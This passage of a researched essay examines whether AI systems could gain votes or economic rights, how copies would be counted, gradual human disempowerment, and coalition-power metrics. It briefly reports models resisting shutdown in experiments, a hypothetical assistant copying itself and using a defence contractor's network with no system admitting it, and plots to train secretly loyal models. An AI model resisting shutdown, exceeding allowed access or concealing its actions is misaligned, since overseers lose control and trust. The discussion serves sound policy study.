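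Salib and Goldstein base this argument on human safety rather than AI welfare, so it does not depend on AI systems having feelings or a claim to justice, and it gives no direct support to AI voting. Companies have these economic rights without a vote in national elections. An opinion piece from the Future of Life Institute argues that legal personhood requires only the ability to sue and be sued, and that lawmakers can mostly decide on further rights one by one.

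### Would economic rights lead to political ones?

Economic rights have sometimes come before political ones. In England, Acts of 1870 and 1882 gave married women control of their own property, and the first women gained the parliamentary vote in 1918. Some suffragists refused to pay tax to a parliament they could not elect. But in most countries, foreign residents can own homes and pay taxes yet cannot vote in national elections. Owning property helped the suffragists argue for the vote, but their claim to it came from being equal members of society.

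A democracy would find it harder to refuse AI systems the vote if it made them citizens. Saudi Arabia made the robot Sophia a citizen, which Szentgáli-Tóth thinks it did mainly for political and commercial reasons. A democracy that did the same would have to let its robot citizens vote or explain why some adult citizens could not.

The safety argument for giving AI systems economic rights could also extend to political rights. An AI system that owned a billion pounds would have reason to worry that a human parliament would confiscate the money, even if an earlier parliament had promised not to. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century because poor people threatening revolution would not trust promises of future redistribution unless they had the power to enforce them. AI systems might similarly distrust property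 rights that only humans could vote on. However, courts in many countries protect the property of foreigners and companies that have no vote, and they could do the same for AI systems.

AI systems with money could influence politics without voting. *Human Indignity* (2018) points out that an algorithm that controls a company might gain the company's rights to free speech and perhaps to political spending. American companies, like super PACs, may spend without limit on campaigns if they act independently of the candidates, so a rich AI system could pay for a campaign to extend its own rights. Legislators could limit this by adapting the American rule for foreign nationals, most of whom may own businesses in the United States but may not spend money on elections there.

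A legislature could restrict AI systems' economic rights again if granting them turned out to be a mistake. The vote would be harder to withdraw than property rights, because AI voters would have helped elect the legislators who had to decide. Alexander and colleagues note that a recall of a dangerous model would have to respect any fundamental rights it had. But *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that such rights need not prevent a shutdown, because courts already balance one person's rights against another's and could approve a shutdown through a fair procedure. The paper adds that advanced systems may be less willing to cooperate with people who can delete them at will.

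## How would votes be counted if voters could be copied?

If a parliament gave some AI systems the vote, election officials would have to work out how many AI voters there are. People are fairly easy to count because each has one body and takes about 18 years to become a voter. A party that wants 20,000 more supporters by next spring has to persuade people who already exist. If it could instead copy an AI voter that already supports it, it would only have to pay for the computers.

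In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider machines that have experiences, desires and the ability to make their own decisions. They point out that anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, and that owners could keep adding hardware as long as the copies' work paid for it. If the number of copies doubled every month, one AI voter would become more than a million in 20 months.

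Suppose 30,000 people vote in a town's election for mayor, and running one copy of an AI system long enough to register and vote costs £2 (an invented price). A property developer could outvote the whole town for just over £60,000. She wouldn't have to bribe anybody or forge a ballot, since every copy would be as eligible to vote as the original.

Copying could also change who governs without anyone trying to rig an election. Shulman and Bostrom note that if digital minds were a huge majority, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over property law and welfare payments. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that they confuse one being whose interests outweigh a human's with many beings whose combined interests outweigh those of humans. That may weaken their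 wider argument about welfare, but it makes little difference to elections, because a majority of digital minds would outvote humans even if each counted for only as much as one person.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a list of tentative claims, concludes that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any given cause, society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, a critical post, finds the list too anthropomorphic because it adapts human-rights ideas to a world they may no longer describe. Voting illustrates the difficulty because one person, one vote assumes that officials can tell what counts as one voter.

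### What counts as one AI?

Suppose a company has trained one model and is running 50,000 copies of it on polling day. Customers know these copies as 300 named characters, each with its own memories. Some of the characters manage 12 registered companies. The electoral roll could list 1, 50,000, 300 or 12 AI voters, depending on whether it counts models, copies, characters or companies.

- The weights are the numbers that training produces. Officials could identify the file that contains them, but a little retraining creates a different file, and the weights do nothing until somebody runs them.
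- An instance is one running copy. It may last only seconds, and its operator can start thousands more.
- A persona is a character with a name, a manner and perhaps a memory. Several instances can present the same persona at once, and an operator can invent another by writing a paragraph.
- A registered legal entity is easy to count, but the number depends on how many forms people have filed.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story in which a user lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends small, cheap models to test nearby routers. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because something in this group has used a defence contractor's network. By then the small models no longer exist, and none of the remaining systems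 admits to approving the use of that network.

Arbel and colleagues want to group AI systems by their goals to deter them from causing harm. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law has to treat the twins separately. But if both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on. The law then has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

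Under this approach, 50,000 copies with one shared goal would get a single vote. But a human couple who agree about everything still get two votes. In *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, the philosopher says how to count copies depends on the purpose of voting. If the purpose is to gather different perspectives and find the truth, thousands of minds that reason identically add very little, just as nine copies of one model judge a flood risk no better than one. If the purpose is to add up preferences, every mind should count, however similar it is to the others. Even then, officials would need to know whether copies are separate minds. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice.

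The behaviour of AI systems doesn't settle this either. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which some models resisted shutdown more often when told that no other copy of them existed. They take this as a sign that some models care about their copies as they do about themselves. But one model resisted less when the researchers asked it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself", so the results depend heavily on wording.

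### Could a company register serve as an electoral roll?

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal person, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. Each of its legal actions would carry a digital certificate, so that anyone harmed could trace the action to the A-corp and its human owners.

The A-corp is also supposed to sort AI systems into groups with shared goals, without officials having to inspect those goals. An AI system that holds the A-corp's digital key controls its money. If it gives full access to a system with different goals, that system may waste the money or break the law and cause the A-corp to lose its property. A sensible keyholder would share full control only with systems that share its goals, and A-corps whose keyholders chose badly would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the remaining A-corps to behave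 like single agents, though nobody has tested this.

The A-corp was designed to deal with liability and would work badly as a way to distribute votes. Its designers expect the cost of registration and starting capital to discourage AI systems from creating A-corps in huge numbers, but giving each A-corp a vote would create a strong reason to form more. At a hypothetical £500 each, 20,000 votes would cost £10 million, and the buyer could recover some of that by closing the A-corps after the election. A human owner who controlled several A-corps could also gain several extra votes, much like the Delaware man who voted on behalf of the companies he managed.

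Arbel and colleagues expect humans to keep the vote and use it to regulate A-corps, and they do not propose votes for A-corps themselves. But parts of their scheme could help an election authority if AI systems gained votes. Certificates could stop one registered voter from voting twice, and ownership records could show that 5,000 entities belonged to the same person. Parliament would still have to decide how many votes those entities should have in total.

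### Limiting the votes of copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any restriction on digital minds by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. By that test, a limit on copies need not be prejudice against machines. They think societies would limit reproduction if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, because otherwise some people would create far more children than they could support. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change to stop whoever could afford the most duplicates from winning every election.

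Here are six possible rules.

| Rule | What it protects | How somebody could game it |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per lineage, which an original and its copies share | Other voters' influence, against mass copying | Alter the copies slightly and register them as new lineages |
| Limits on copying | Other voters' influence and the welfare budget | Copy in secret, or gain control of the permits |
| A waiting period before a copy can vote | The next election, against a sudden rush of voters | Make the copies years in advance |
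| A fixed share of votes for all AI systems | The human majority, except in close elections | Gain control of the whole share |
| A separate chamber | Human control of the main chamber | Block bills to win unrelated concessions |
| A voice without a vote | Human control of the final decision | Flood legislators with arguments, or mislead them |

Shulman and Bostrom mention a version of the lineage rule in which people who duplicate themselves share their voting power with their copies. If a woman made 99 copies of herself, she and the copies would each have a hundredth of a vote, so she would gain nothing. A company has no vote to share, so the law would need another rule for copies that companies make.

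The lineage rule becomes less fair as copies' lives diverge. If a voter duplicated himself at 30, by 50 one of the two might own a fishing boat and the other might teach in a city. It would be hard to justify giving them half a vote each when identical twins have a full vote each. A law could combine the lineage rule with a waiting period by giving copies full votes after they had lived separately for, say, 18 years.

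That period would have to be measured in calendar time. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. Even at 1,000 times human speed, a new copy would live through 18 years of experience in under a week. The law would also have to exclude time when a copy was switched off. Otherwise an owner could store 20,000 copies cheaply and switch them on for polling day.

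Shulman and Bostrom suggest limiting the copying itself, through quotas or a bond that covers the needs of the new minds. A bond would favour the rich, while quotas would give power to whoever allocated them. Bostrom and Shulman add that society would need to be able to govern what happens on any computer, including private ones, that can run digital minds. They suggest an AI inspector that reports crimes and then deletes its memory of the inspection. Protecting elections would require less surveillance, because a secret copy cannot vote unless it gets onto the electoral roll.

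Bostrom and Shulman also say that copies from illegal mass production might be given less political power than similar minds, to reduce the incentive to make them. But the copies would not have broken the law themselves. Many countries once similarly penalised children born outside marriage by restricting what they could inherit, and have since abandoned those rules.

Another option is to make AI systems' votes count for less. Sebo asks whether beings that are less likely to matter morally should have less weight, but worries that humans and AI systems would each rank their own kind higher. Copying would defeat this rule too. If officials thought an AI system had a 1% chance of mattering and gave it a hundredth of a vote, its owner could make 100 times as many copies to make up for the smaller vote.

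### How much power would 20,000 votes give?

A fixed share avoids that problem, because extra copies do not give AI systems more votes. Suppose one million people vote in a referendum on a reservoir, and AI systems share 20,000 votes, just under 2% of all votes. Humans back the reservoir by 505,000 to 495,000. If the AI systems all vote against it, the reservoir loses by 515,000 to 505,000.

This AI bloc could reverse any result among human voters that was closer than 51% to 49%, a margin of 20,000 votes. In 1995, Quebec voters rejected a proposal for sovereignty by about 54,000 votes out of 4.7 million, a margin of 1.2 points. An AI bloc of the same relative size would have had about 93,000 votes, enough to change the outcome.

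The bloc is powerful mainly because its members vote together. If each of the 20,000 AI voters chose by coin toss, one side would lead by only about 113 votes on average. If they split 60 to 40, the lead would be 4,000. Bostrom and Shulman note that copying an AI can produce a population with identical motives, as long as the AI's goals do not refer to itself. A trade union with 20,000 members could have the same power in theory, but its members rarely all agree, and a party can win some of them over.

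The bloc could also influence policy without changing who wins an election. In a close race, both parties would have a reason to offer it what it wanted, or to court the company that trained it.

A larger share would make the effect much stronger. Most participants in the 2024 study described earlier approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in a decision and politicians the rest. Under that split, if all of the AI's weight went to one side of a yes-or-no question, more than two-thirds of the politicians would have to vote the other way to overrule it.

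A fixed share also doesn't remove the need to count AI systems, because somebody has to decide how they cast their 20,000 votes. If each copy has an equal say in that decision, whoever makes the most copies controls all 20,000. The share limits that person's power, but they may still decide the referendum.

### A separate chamber or a voice without a vote

With a separate chamber, AI systems could vote on bills that concern them without outvoting humans in the main one. But the two chambers would often disagree about which bills those are. A tax on electricity, for example, raises the cost of running every model and of heating many homes. If the AI chamber could block such a tax, it could demand something unrelated in return for passing it. If it could only delay bills, as the British House of Lords can with most legislation, it would have less bargaining power. Parliament would still need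 a way to allocate its seats among AI systems.

Sebo distinguishes stakeholders, whose interests a decision should take into account, from participants, who help to make it. Legislators could treat AI systems as stakeholders by hearing their evidence in committee, while keeping all the votes themselves. Similarly, the members who represent Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico in the US House of Representatives can speak in debates but cannot vote on the final passage of a bill.

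Copying would bring the smallest advantage under a rule that gave AI systems a voice but no vote, because a committee that has heard an argument once learns nothing from 10,000 repetitions, provided it can recognise them. This makes it the safest of the six rules for a country that cannot yet determine what counts as one AI. But legislators could listen politely and change nothing, which would be unfair to the AI systems if they were entitled to equal membership.

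### Designing voters who protect the minority

Shulman and Bostrom also consider how humans might stay safe after digital minds outnumber them. They imagine giving digital minds 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. Because they expect digital minds to make the world vastly richer, they think this small share might be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything. The digital minds would lose almost nothing by leaving it to humans.

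But a digital majority could later vote to take that share as well. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that one answer may be to create a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold the agreement, including when they design their successors. They compare this with engineering children's genes to instil particular attitudes, which many people would find wrong. However, they point out that the makers of a digital mind may have no neutral starting point, because they have to give it some preferences.

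Even if that is acceptable, human safety would depend on those preferences surviving many generations of copying and editing. Whoever designed the voters would also have enormous power over elections, as OpenMind would have over Emma's vote. Society would still have to regulate the production of digital minds, because a company could make enough voters without this commitment to humans to outvote all the others.

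## How could people lose political control while the law stays the same?

People could keep every vote, with no AI system on the electoral roll, and still lose most of their influence over government. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen without a coup, an AI rebellion or any change to the constitution. People influence their societies deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because companies, armies and governments can't run without them. AI could take away the influence that comes from being needed by doing the same work more cheaply, and voting may then achieve less than it does now.

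### Why governments need their citizens

In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and rebel army units seized Berlin and declared a new German government. Many civil servants refused to carry out its orders, workers across the country went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days. Kapp had soldiers, but he couldn't govern without clerks, railway workers and power-station crews. If AI systems had been running payments, trains and power stations, a strike would have hurt him much less.

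Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to ordinary government. A state needs its citizens' labour, taxes, and service in the army and police. This dependence gives governments a reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. It also helps protect the vote, because a president who ignored an election result would need millions of people to keep working, paying taxes and obeying orders. If AI supplied the labour, revenue and force, elections could continue on schedule, but a government would risk less by ignoring the results.

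This has some historical support. In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), von Knebel reviews the political science on why rulers agreed to share power. Rulers could raise mass armies more easily if they extended political rights, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. Wars also required higher taxes, and taxpayers demanded votes in return. Industrial employers needed educated workers, which made public schooling more attractive to elites. Democracy also paid off economically, with one estimate putting the later gain in income per person at about 20%. Automation could weaken all of these incentives.

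But the review leaves room for doubt. Von Knebel points out that the gains from schooling took decades to arrive and were spread over the whole economy, so a single factory owner had little reason to want it. He also focuses on transitions that leaders started or helped along, where elites' calculations are bound to look important, and mostly leaves out revolutions. A right can also outlast the need that produced it. Britain kept its elections after ending conscription in the early 1960s, although its governments still needed workers and taxpayers.

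Other institutions might still hold a government to account after it stops needing its citizens. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an online essay, discusses what some researchers call democracy's "protective belt" of civil society, the rule of law and established political parties. A court, for example, can order an election even if the government doesn't need the voters, but somebody has to enforce the order. The essay notes that these institutions depend on the underlying distribution of power.

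### Why each replacement can look reasonable

Suppose a county employs 40 caseworkers to decide benefit claims, and an AI system could decide them in minutes instead of weeks. The manager wants shorter queues, the finance director wants to save £2 million a year, and the claimants want their money, so they all have a good reason to agree to use it.

The caseworkers could also refuse an unlawful order, tell a journalist about a cruel rule, or go on strike, though none of this was in their job descriptions. Suppose the county's residents would together pay £3 million a year to keep the protection this gave them. Replacing the caseworkers is then a bad bargain for the residents, but the county's accounts show only the saving. Replacing them in one office makes almost no difference to that protection, and a manager who kept her caseworkers for the sake of democracy would have to explain the queues.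 If every office replaces its caseworkers, however, the state no longer depends on officials who can refuse.

Companies face stronger pressure to replace workers with AI, because a firm that keeps its staff while its rivals automate may lose customers. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, so businesses respond less to what they want. People also have less to give to unions, newspapers and campaigns. Culture could also come to depend less on people. Until recently, every song, slogan and ideology needed people to create it and pass it on. If AI systems produce most of the news and entertainment, and keep many people company, ideas that are bad for people could spread with less human resistance.

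Kulveit and colleagues think that these changes would reinforce one another. Rich AI companies could lobby for weaker regulation, which would speed up automation, and AI-generated media could make the result seem normal. People who lose influence in one part of society usually try to recover it through another, as when low-wage workers vote for a higher minimum wage. That becomes harder if the government depends on revenue from AI companies and voters learn about the issue from those companies' products. The links could also help people, since a government that acted early could tax AI profits, distribute the money and support independent journalism.

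*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that depending on AI doesn't have to end in disempowerment. It considers disempowerment permanent when people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of ever restoring it. A county that could rehire caseworkers within a year would not meet the second condition. The paper also notes that people might remain prosperous throughout, so rising incomes would not prove they were still in control.

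### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing their citizens' work. Kuwait has no personal income tax and relies mainly on oil. Political scientists call such countries rentier states, and many argue that a ruler who doesn't need to tax citizens has less reason to bargain with them.

AI could push other countries in this direction by shrinking the taxes they collect on work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour taxes, as a share of national income:

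(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)).

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, including AI, and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work responds to tax. If *ε* is 1 and *α* rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the maximum falls from 37.5% to about 9%. The government would then need another source of revenue, and AI companies would be the obvious one.

#### Does oil really weaken democracy?

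Many studies have found that dictatorships with more oil are less likely to become democracies. Haber and Menaldo challenged these studies in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2008). Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, some of them older than the oil industry. A country with a weak economy might also depend on oil because it has little else to sell, and might have had a dictator anyway. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, and they found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and the undermining of democracy. The version published in 2011 identifies fixed, unobserved differences between countries as the most serious source of error in the earlier studies.

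In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data, which run from 1800 to 2006. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but they find a pronounced effect from about 1980. They argue that foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments gained control of it during the 1970s, and that only then could the money help keep rulers in power.

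If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI on a government would depend heavily on who collects the profits. A state that owned its leading AI company, or taxed it heavily, would resemble an oil state after the 1970s. A country that rented all its AI from abroad would lose wage taxes without gaining the profits. It would be poorer but would still need whatever taxes its citizens could pay. It would also depend on its foreign supplier, which is a different threat to self-government.

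Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on AI use that a country would collect where the customer is, so that companies could not avoid it by moving profits abroad. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes.) The tax could rescue a government's budget, but it would do less to restore citizens' bargaining power, because the revenue would still come from AI and not from their work. The government would still need consumers with money to spend, though, because the tax falls on consumption. Irwin and colleagues want governments to adopt it while they still have an incentive to look after people.

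#### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of this research is about whether dictatorships with oil become democracies. Gradual disempowerment is also a concern for existing democracies, and Norway is the encouraging example among them. Norway had held competitive elections for generations when companies found large oil fields there in 1969, and it is still a democracy. But Norwegians also pay high taxes and do most of the country's work, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their labor.

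The Gulf states complicate the argument that people have political influence when the state needs their work. Foreigners do most of the work in Kuwait and Qatar, yet they have almost no political influence. Being needed evidently doesn't give workers influence if the state can deport and replace them. Citizens do much less of the essential work, but many receive secure government jobs and generous subsidies. People in an automated economy could plausibly also live comfortably with little say in government, at least while their rulers remain generous.

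Unlike oil, AI profits can also be moved abroad. Von Knebel discusses the political scientist Carles Boix's theory that elites fear democracy less when they can take their wealth abroad, because voters then cannot tax it heavily. On that theory, the owners of AI companies might have less reason than the rulers of oil-rich countries to oppose elections. But they might also have less to fear from voters, which worries Kulveit and colleagues.

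### Would loyal AI systems prevent this?

The main objection to the paper appeared in the discussion under it on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Suppose engineers could make every AI system reliably do what its user wants. A minister could then ask her AI whether a planned reform would eventually leave her powerless, and she would reject it if the answer was yes. Shareholders and board members could do the same. They would only need to want to keep their own power, even if they weren't wise or public-spirited.

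Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, credits this point to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and others, and partly accepts it. He suggests that gradual disempowerment may be a subset or extension of the alignment problem, because AI systems loyal to a person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem for them.

The authors' main reply is that competition can lead people to give up control. Suppose two rival groups have equally capable, loyal AI. One tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. The other adds the condition that its human members must stay in charge, so its AI has to wait while people read reports and hold meetings. If AI systems can simulate a meeting in seconds, that wait is a serious disadvantage. The first group wins, but its members had to give up control to do so, and neither group's members are left in charge.

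This depends on whether staying in charge sets the careful group back once or slows its growth every year. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. If the careful group loses a fifth of its resources once, and both then grow at the same rate, it keeps 44% of the total indefinitely. But if it grows by 20% a year while its rival grows by 30%, its share drops to 31% after ten years and 8% after thirty. Greenblatt's side of the debate expects something closer to a single loss and doubts that the winner would take everything. The other side expects the pressure to continue. Nobody has measured the one-time loss or the slower growth, and both may differ between a war and a peaceful market.

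An agreement could solve the problem, since each group might prefer to keep humans in charge if the other did too. Loyal AI systems could help negotiate and monitor one. The paper accepts that things may go well if such agreements are easy to negotiate and monitor. If they are hard, people could see the danger and still be unable to avoid it, as countries sometimes are in an arms race.

Another reply is that the AI systems might not be loyal to citizens. Companies and ministries deploy most of them, so an assistant might faithfully serve a ministry that was gradually ceasing to do what citizens want. Ministers themselves often do what keeps their departments running. Someone who asked a government-supplied assistant how to force radical reform might get a polite refusal. Giving each citizen a personal AI representative would help only partly, for the reasons Kulveit gave in his separate essay.

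Even if the objection is right, loyal AIs would mostly protect people who already have power. A shareholder with a loyal AI could keep her shares, but a bus driver who has lost his job would have little for his AI to defend. Some humans would still control the government, which would be much better than no human control, but the country might no longer be a democracy in any useful sense.

### How this differs from a seizure of power

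A few people could also use AI to take power deliberately. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the researcher Rose Hadshar, describes a small group of elites gaining control over political and economic decisions. The head of an AI company might secretly train models to obey him and then sell them to the government. A president might give the army AI systems loyal to her personally and then cancel the next election.

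Such a plot is planned by people, so investigators can look for evidence of it. Engineers can test models for hidden loyalties, and lawmakers can require several officials to approve an order to a military system. These measures would do little about what happened in the county's benefits office, where everybody acted openly and nobody wanted to weaken democracy. Slowing that process would require rules about which jobs must stay with people, or new ways for citizens to influence a government that no longer needs them.

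Still, Hadshar is concerned that the two dangers compound each other, because people who have lost their economic importance are less able to resist. Kapp's coup would have had a better chance in a country that had already automated its civil service for ordinary reasons. A government that keeps human officials in a few essential services would therefore protect itself against both dangers.

### When deliberation becomes a cost

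Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes another way institutions might lose the ability to overrule AI. Sahoo imagines governments that already use artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. The paper first argues that visible crises attract attention, money and staff, while slow dangers do not.

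A flood agency could lose control of its decisions without any change in the law. After a bad winter, news coverage focuses on flooded homes, so ministers spend the budget on pumps and emergency payments. An AI system can distribute these within hours, and a committee that wants three weeks to discuss priorities looks like an obstacle, so the agency cuts it. The agency also keeps pulling its experienced engineers away from planning the next thirty years of defences to deal with emergencies, and they leave. Ten years later, the AI recommends abandoning a stretch of coast. The agency still has the legal power to refuse, but nobody on its staff knows enough to challenge the recommendation.

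Sahoo models this loss with an equation. Let *C* be the human capacity to contest the AI's recommendations, and *D* the share of decisions that people delegate without deliberating. From one year to the next,

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ(1 − *δD*ₜ − *α*),

where *δ* is the rate of loss from delegation and *α* (unrelated to the *α* in the tax formula) is an extra loss that applies only in years when people leave their capacity unused. The main estimates are 0.08 for *δ* and 0.09 for *α*. If an agency delegates everything, it keeps 83% of its capacity each year, which leaves about half after four years and 6% after fifteen. Delegation also rises as capacity falls, so the process feeds itself. The paper puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years, or anywhere from 8 to 50 years under other assumptions.

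Sahoo reports that the decline reaches this point under every set of assumptions tested, but the equation largely guarantees a decline. Every term in the brackets reduces *C*, and none represents hiring or training. If new staff added 0.17 to the bracket each year, capacity would hold steady even under full delegation. The equation leaves out whether agencies would pay for that staff, which is the important question.

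The paper's only historical test is a series of US federal budgets. By Sahoo's classification, spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after inflation, and never recovered from the financial crisis. Sahoo also writes that prevention fell from 86% to 52% of total federal spending. That cannot be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion is only around 5% of that. The percentages may refer to prevention and crisis spending alone. Almost all of the decline happened before agencies could have delegated much to advanced AI, so the series is not evidence that AI removes human judgment, though it might show that crises crowd out prevention.

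The argument is therefore theoretical, as Sahoo partly acknowledges in the paper's list of limitations, but it does identify a weakness in a popular safeguard, the right to challenge an AI decision. This right gives little protection if the agency no longer has people who can judge the challenge, and a complaints procedure that almost never succeeds may even make the system look more legitimate than it is. Sahoo proposes protected budgets for prevention and a list of major decisions that people must deliberate on themselves, even when this is slower.

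### What officials are doing with AI now

Legislators and officials have begun to use AI to write rules. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters that a councillor had drafted with ChatGPT. He told his colleagues only after the vote. He had chosen the aim, but ChatGPT added ideas, including a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a meter. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The UAE has also announced a programme of AI-assisted lawmaking.

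These cases show that software can supply the words of a law, and sometimes part of its content, but not that legislators have lost control of policy. Human staff and lobbyists have long written bills that members barely read. As with the AI advice to the UAE's cabinet, outsiders can't judge the software's effect without comparing the drafts with the final texts.

Figures on how often officials overrule automated advice are more direct evidence. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks changed the result in about 0.6% of cases. In Spain, a system assesses the risk of domestic violence, and police accepted its scores about 95% of the time, according to officials quoted in the New York Times in 2024. Both systems were much simpler than current AI.

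Low figures like Poland's could mean that clerks missed most of the software's mistakes or that there were few to catch. If the software put 5% of people in the wrong group, the clerks left at least 4.4% there. If it was wrong about only 0.5%, they could have caught every mistake. The procedure can also affect how often officials overrule the software. In Britain, documents published in 2024 showed that immigration officials had to write an explanation if they rejected one tool's recommendation, but not if they accepted it. A busy official might agree with the tool to avoid the paperwork.

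Officials do not always defer to software. In experiments in the Netherlands, the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no general tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. But the decisions were hypothetical, and participants did not have a backlog of other cases to get through.

The evidence that AI is replacing government staff is weaker. In a British trial published in 2025, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no good evidence that the time its staff saved had made them more productive. In the United States, the federal civilian workforce shrank by more than 200,000 in 2025, but mainly because the administration encouraged resignations and cut jobs, and some of the work may have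 stopped altogether.

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with how much governments still need their citizens, which none of these figures measures. Tax revenue is a better indicator, though a crude one. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions still bring in about half of all tax revenue, and most of that money comes from people's work.

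## How can a shift of decisions from people to AI be measured?

Tax revenue gives a rough idea of how much a government needs its citizens, but it doesn't show who settles the government's decisions. According to The Decoder's *Study warns*, Kulveit and colleagues wanted researchers to develop measures of human disempowerment in business, culture and politics. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose one such measure, based on which groups can settle a decision and how many humans those groups contain.

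### Decisive and minimal coalitions

The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. In a council of nine that needs five votes to decide, any five members form a decisive coalition, and so do any six. A minimal coalition is a decisive coalition that can no longer settle the choice if any one member leaves. Any five councillors form a minimal coalition, but six do not, because the five who remain after one leaves can still decide.

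Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- The distribution of decisive coalitions shows whether many different combinations of members can settle a choice or only a few.
- Minimal coalition size is the number of members that such a combination needs.
- The composition of minimal coalitions shows how many of those members are human.

They also describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency, and each would affect the nine-member council differently.

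Human disenfranchisement means that fewer humans take part in decisions. If a nine-member council abolished four seats and let software do their work, the remaining five members would decide by a majority of three. The number of minimal coalitions, the smallest groups that can pass a decision, would fall from 126 to 10, and their size from five members to three, although every member would still be human.

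AI enfranchisement means that AI systems themselves gain decision-making power. If they took over some of the nine seats, a decision would still need five votes, but some minimal coalitions would include AI systems.

Under AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the human decision-makers. The council could still have nine human members and all 126 of its minimal coalitions, so counting the votes would show no change.

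### A council with AI members

Suppose a council has nine human members and needs five votes to pass a decision. It has 126 minimal coalitions, because there are 126 ways to choose five members from nine. If AI systems take three of the seats, only six minimal coalitions are all human, because there are six ways to choose five people from the remaining six. The other 120 each include at least one AI system. Humans still hold two-thirds of the seats, but fewer than 5% of the minimal coalitions include no AI system.

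This count treats the three AI members as independent. If they are copies of one model and always vote together, they act as a single member with three votes. The bloc can then pass a motion with any two humans, which gives 15 minimal coalitions, or 21 with the six all-human ones that remain.

The Banzhaf index calculates each member's share of power by counting swings, the cases in which a coalition wins with that member and would lose without them. The mathematician Lionel Penrose devised the underlying measure in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in the 1960s.

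The AI bloc has a swing whenever two, three or four of the six humans are on its side, because they have too few votes alone and enough with the bloc's three. The number of such cases is

C(6, 2) + C(6, 3) + C(6, 4) = 15 + 20 + 15 = 50,

where C(6, 2) is the number of ways to choose two people from six.

A human has a swing only in a coalition with exactly five votes. She may be there with the bloc and one of the other five humans, which can happen in five ways. Or she may be there with four of the other five humans and no bloc, which can also happen in five ways. Each human therefore has 10 swings, and the six of them have 60. The bloc's share is

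50 / (50 + 60) ≈ 45%.

The AI systems hold a third of the seats but have almost half of the voting power. If they voted independently, their combined share of the power would be a third.

The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of AI seats, again assuming that the AI members always vote together.

| AI seats | Minimal coalitions | All-human minimal coalitions | Fewest humans needed to pass a motion | AI share of power |
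|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 126 | 5 | 0% |
| 1 | 126 | 56 | 4 | 11% |
| 2 | 56 | 21 | 3 | 25% |
| 3 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 45% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The fourth AI seat adds 30 percentage points to the bloc's power, while the first adds only 11. Moon and Boudreaux want their metrics to detect this sort of acceleration. A council that counted only seats would see the same change each time, one seat in nine, and might not notice that later seats add more power.

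Three human councillors who always voted together would have the same 45%, so the index does not show that AI votes are especially powerful.

### The end state

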